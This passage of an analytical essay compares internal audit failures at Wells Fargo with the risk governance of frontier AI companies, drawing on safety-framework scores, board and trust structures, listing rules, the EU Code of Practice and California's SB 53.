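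The OCC found that Julian nevertheless failed to ensure the audit plan adequately covered the misconduct in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The auditors monitored the business, but the OCC did not accept this as an effective substitute for testing its controls. It also found that Julian did not adequately escalate the problem and that McLinko failed to stay independent of the business he audited. It called both men's conduct reckless.

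Risk managers in the first two lines did not make up for this. Michael Loughlin, the chief risk officer, testified that the risk committee knew about the problem after the newspaper articles. He settled with the OCC for $1.25 million. In January, the OCC (2025) also found that Claudia Russ Anderson, the retail business's own first-line risk officer, had failed to credibly challenge the sales incentives. According to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*, the regulator alleged that she had successfully pushed to delete information about dismissals from a memo for a board committee. If that is true, the board lacked the kind of information that Schuett wants internal audit to provide.

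The executives disputed the case, and its ending leaves some doubt. The OCC ordered Julian to pay $7 million and McLinko $1.5 million. According to American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*, the regulator had first asked Julian for $2 million, and he had fought the charges for more than five years. Both men appealed to a federal court. Three months after its decision, the OCC (2025) settled with Julian for $100,000 and McLinko for $50,000, which ended the appeal, and issued personal cease-and-desist orders. It later settled with Russ Anderson without a payment, down from $10 million. She told American Banker that Wells Fargo was no different from other banks and that 5,300 dismissals over five years were not many for 6,000 branches. The judge who had heard the cases for the OCC speculated that it settled because it did not expect federal appeals courts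 to support it. The OCC maintains that its actions were fully supported.

The findings about what the two auditors should have done therefore come from the regulator, and no appeals court ruled on them. The basic sequence of events is less doubtful, because Julian admitted that he had read both newspaper articles, and the bank's own reports ranked the risk. Wells Fargo's chief auditor had a direct line to the board's audit committee, which on paper solved the problem Schuett describes. But this did not ensure that the auditors tested the right things or that the board received a strong enough warning.

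Julian and McLinko also argued that the OCC should judge them only by the IIA's professional standards, and that their experts had shown they met the applicable standards. The OCC replied that the IIA's standards are a baseline for internal auditors in general, and applied its own, stricter rules for banks.

### Adding more lines

Arndorfer and Minto would count bank supervisors and external auditors as a fourth line, working closely with internal audit. Each has information the others lack, so sharing it regularly could help all of them. Arndorfer and Minto also warn that new disclosure requirements could backfire if they lead people to change what they do or record.

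The OCC already supervised Wells Fargo, but Russ Anderson says it "never really paid much attention" to sales practices until the Los Angeles city attorney sued the bank in May 2015. She is hardly neutral, as the OCC accused her of misleading its examiners that same year. Still, the newspaper had reported the misconduct about eighteen months before the lawsuit, so an outside line of defense can also be slow.

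Other proposals have five lines. Schuett cites the "five lines of assurance", which several scholars and organizations developed and Leech and Hanlon described in 2016. The consultancy Treliant makes executive management the fourth line and the board the fifth, because they establish a bank's risk culture. Davies and Zhivitskaya object that extra lines would overcomplicate the model and that neither firms nor regulators want structural changes. The IIA's version also already includes the board, management and external assurance providers, so much of the difference is whether they are called lines. Adding lines could also make things worse if the problem is that people rely on each other to act.

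### Whether the evidence carries over to AI companies

Schuett offers several explanations for the lack of good evidence. Researchers cannot run randomized trials on how companies organize themselves, and companies are hard to compare because they implement the model in different ways. Scholars may also prefer to study financial performance, since most practitioners care mainly about that.

The point about trials applies to whole companies, but not to everything inside them. A company with more units than its auditors can visit in a year could choose at random which to audit first. Carcello and colleagues' comparison would then be close to an experiment, and it could use recorded incidents instead of managers' impressions. A large AI company could do this with its own product teams, though it would probably have too few to detect anything but a large effect.

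Schuett also doubts that more evidence from other industries would settle the matter, because AI companies focus more on research than most companies do and a general-purpose technology poses broader risks than other products. He thinks the model's effect depends mostly on how a company implements it, so AI companies should ask how to implement it effectively rather than whether it is effective. But this assumes that an effective way exists and that a company can find it, and the banks' experience is a reason to doubt at least the second assumption.

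The failures in banking probably carry over to AI companies better than the favorable studies do. A risk manager at an AI company could also accept a false answer, and an auditor could also report too late. The favorable studies come from companies whose auditors could draw on established methods, which frontier AI lacked when Schuett wrote. Auditors at AI companies would probably have to start from the IIA's general standards, which the OCC considered insufficient for a bank.

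## What AI companies' documents and the rules show

When Schuett wrote his paper on internal audit, frontier AI developers did not seem to have an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee, or to use the three lines model. He relied on public information and noted that companies might keep such structures private or call them something else. He could not tell whether they had a central risk team. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council focused mostly on upholding the company's ethics principles. Large technology companies had internal auditors, but these mostly dealt with business risks.

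OpenAI now has a safety committee that can halt releases, Anthropic is now a listed company, and the EU now has a code of practice that closely follows the three lines. But no frontier AI company appears to have publicly described a complete version of the model for AI risk, and internal audit is the part they mention least.

### What companies promise in their safety frameworks

The most detailed evidence is about what companies promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the safety frameworks that 12 companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They work at SaferAI, an organization that rates how AI companies manage risk, and took their 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework gets 0% if it does not mention the topic, 25% for a partial treatment with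 few details, 75% for a substantial one, and 100% only if it meets the highest standard. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider".

The median score for risk governance was 20%. The table shows this score for each company, along with two of the criteria behind it.

| Company | Risk governance overall | Executive risk officer | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 75% | 25% |
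| G42 | 38% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 10% |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | 10% |
| Magic | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 7% | 25% | 0% |
| Median | 20% | 0% | 0% |

SaferAI helped G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which is a reason for some caution about G42's second place.

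The first line is vague in most frameworks. Only Microsoft clearly names the executives who own the risks. No company has a central second-line function that coordinates all its AI risk management. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and recommends safeguards, comes closest to a second line. The group scored 90% for advice but only 50% for challenging management, because OpenAI's leaders can make decisions without it.

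Anthropic has the only clearly described risk officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell which line this person belongs to. The officer approves decisions to train or release models and also oversees how the company carries out its framework. In Schuett's chart, approving those decisions is a job for the first line, while overseeing the framework is mostly a job for the second.

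Microsoft had the highest score for internal audit, 50%, based on one statement that its framework is subject to the company's general governance procedures, including independent internal audit. It is unclear whether the auditors would examine the AI risks themselves or only check that staff followed the procedure. G42 promises internal audits of compliance with its policy. Anthropic mentions internal compliance reviews but no internal audit function.

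The main limit of these scores is that they measure published commitments, which may differ from practice. xAI had committed to sharing its test results but released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a company would normally report them. Conversely, Amazon and Meta scored 0% on internal audit, although both are large listed companies that almost certainly have internal auditors. Their zeros show only that their frameworks give these auditors no role in managing AI risk. The criteria also reward a company for having a process regardless of its quality, so a company could score well by promising an audit and then hiring weak auditors.

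Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best of the 12 companies' provisions on each criterion. It would score 75% for governance, far above the median. They suggest that good governance practices exist but most companies have not adopted them, whereas the methods for risk analysis may be missing. This fits Schuett's advice to borrow from other industries instead of inventing something new. For internal audit, however, a company that copied the best of the 12 would score only 50%, the same as Microsoft.

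Some of the scores are already out of date. xAI weakened its framework during the study, dropping a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 version, which it replaced in February 2026 with one that no longer commits it to pause unilaterally if its safeguards are inadequate. Schuett wanted internal auditors to check whether companies kept such commitments, so auditors at Anthropic would now have less to hold management to.

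### Boards in place of internal auditors

At least one insider has applied the three lines to an AI company. In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, set out what he thought the company would have to do for the development of very powerful AI to go well. He assigned the third line to Anthropic's board, supported by its Long-Term Benefit Trust and outside partners, because they could judge important safety decisions without having made or carried out the plans. He also expected them to approve high-stakes decisions such as releases of new models.

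A commenter replied that the board was not independent, since it then consisted of two executives, an investor and one other person. The objection was fair, but the lack of independence is not the only problem. In Schuett's version of the model, the third line reports to the board. If the board is the third line, nobody inside the company has the job of checking the executives for it. A board that approves releases also makes decisions, which internal auditors may not do.

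The board has changed since Bowman wrote. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, lists seven seats as of 7 October 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, held two, and the investor Yasmin Razavi held a third. The trust fills the other four. It had appointed Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, but its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. So the trust could appoint a majority of the board, but on that date its appointees were only three of the six directors. The chief executive would normally have broken a tie.

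The trust is meant to be independent of management and investors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as a body of five people with no financial stake in the company. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, names four trustees as of October: Stubbs, health executive Neil Buddy Shah, security think tank head Richard Fontaine, and former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust to become an Anthropic executive. A trustee who may later want a job at the company has some reason to stay on good terms with its managers.

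It is unclear how far the trust can restrain the founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust elects and removes a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven founders gets 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. If so, its members would need expert help to tell whether a safety test was sound.

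How much the board decides is also unclear. Under the 2025 framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision and shared it with the board and the trust. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked the law scholar Kevin Frazier who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Frazier did not recall seeing any explicit requirement to defer to the board.

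OpenAI's arrangements are clearer on this point. Since October 2025, a nonprofit foundation has controlled the commercial company and can appoint and remove all its directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker reports that this power is part of an agreement with California's attorney general. Ordinarily, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and either chief executive Sam Altman or someone else the company designates decides.

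This gives OpenAI a strong overseer, a decision-maker and an adviser, which roughly correspond to the board, the first line and the second line. Its framework lacks the third line. The committee can demand reports and information from OpenAI's leaders, but they are the people it oversees, and it could only ask about problems it already suspected. Independence is another concern, because many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, though the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well the company is governed because it has to publish so little.

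### What a stock listing requires

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 on Nasdaq, which has no rule requiring listed companies to have an internal audit function. Nasdaq proposed one in 2013 but withdrew it. The proposal was similar to the New York Stock Exchange's rule, under which listed companies must have an internal audit function that regularly assesses risk management and internal controls for management and the audit committee. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are also listed on Nasdaq, so no listing rule requires their internal audit teams either.

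Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because its founders hold more than half of the votes. A controlled company does not need a majority of independent directors, but it still needs an independent audit committee. US securities law also requires managers of listed companies to assess the company's controls over financial reporting, and at large companies an outside auditor must give an opinion on those controls. A newly listed company has until its second annual report to comply. Many companies build an internal audit team to help with this work.

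These duties concern whether investors can trust the accounts. A company could fulfil all of them without any auditor ever looking at a test for dangerous capabilities. The listing may still help a little, because widening an existing team's duties, as Schuett advised large technology companies to do, is easier than creating a new team.

Corporate law in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, comes closer to addressing safety. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring risks central to their business. In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit to proceed against the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety before a deadly listeria outbreak. Catastrophic misuse of a model is plausibly as central a risk for an AI company as unsafe food is for an ice cream maker. But directors can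 choose the monitoring system, and it need not include internal audit.

### The EU Code of Practice

Measure 8.1 of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is the rule that most resembles Schuett's organization chart. It is in the safety and security chapter, which covers models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Companies that sign this chapter must define who is responsible for managing these risks at every level of the organization. The measure lists four responsibilities and describes an arrangement that satisfies the requirement.

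| Responsibility | Who holds it | Counterpart in the three lines model | At a smaller company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body | Board | One board member may hold it |
| Ownership | The executives who run research or product development, and managers below them | First line | The same |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a CRO, who does not run those activities | Second line | At least one executive, without the explicit bar on running those activities |
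| Assurance | Someone such as a CAE, with the support of internal audit or an equivalent | Third line | The board periodically assesses risk management itself |

The strictest part, in the third row, bars an executive who monitors the risks from also being responsible for the research or products that create them. This would have mattered at Anthropic, which in October 2024 made its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer. In Schuett's chart, the chief scientific officer heads the first line. Anthropic could keep such an arrangement and still meet the measure if another executive monitored the risks, but Kaplan would not count as its independent monitor.

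The assurance provision names the CAE only as an example of who could hold the responsibility, and it allows an "equivalent" to replace the internal audit function. The measure's list of organizational levels that might share the four responsibilities includes internal and external assurance providers only "if available". A company without internal auditors could therefore argue that some other body provides assurance. It would still have to say who tells the board whether risk management is adequate, and in most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, nobody clearly has that task.

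The relief for smaller companies applies to small and medium-sized businesses and to those slightly larger. It makes sense for a company with a few dozen employees, which is too small to justify a separate audit department, but it also removes the independent check on management. The largest developers are far too big to qualify.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires providers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Following the Code is one way to show that they do, and a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had refused to sign. The European Commission can enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It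 has had this power for only four months, since 2 August 2026, which has left little time for a case about who holds which responsibility.

Before the Code was written, Schuett noted that it might include rules on internal audit. The Code's division of roles resembles his chart, but banks and their regulators had used the same division for years, so the resemblance does not show that the drafters took it from him.

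### California's law and the NIST playbook

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets companies decide how to organize their risk management. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, the internal governance practices that will ensure they carry it out. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as one. The law may therefore give companies a reason to promise less, since a developer risks a fine for not setting up an internal audit function only if it has committed to one.

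SB 53 does create one direct channel to the board. Large developers must let employees report dangers anonymously, and must share these reports and the company's responses with their officers and directors at least quarterly. Schuett wanted internal audit to be the contact point for such reports. Under California's law, an employee's warning can reach the directors without any auditors, but the channel depends on someone already suspecting a problem and reporting it, and doesn't require anyone to look for problems.

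The NIST playbook is voluntary and much less specific. It lists the three lines as one of several ways to encourage people to challenge decisions about AI systems, alongside model audits and red-teaming. The accompanying NIST framework also calls for periodic review of the risk management process, with clearly defined roles. Schuett thinks this describes the role of internal audit without naming it, but a company could equally read it as calling for a yearly meeting of the risk team.

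None of these documents shows the public what internal auditors find. No AI company's internal auditors are publicly known to have reported a safety failure to the company's board. The absence of public cases is weak evidence that it has never happened, because such reports are normally confidential. Outsiders learned what Wells Fargo's auditors had and had not done only because a regulator brought charges. Published findings about weak internal controls at AI companies have come from outside evaluators such as METR or from the companies' own announcements, and neither source shows whether an internal auditor had raised the problem first.
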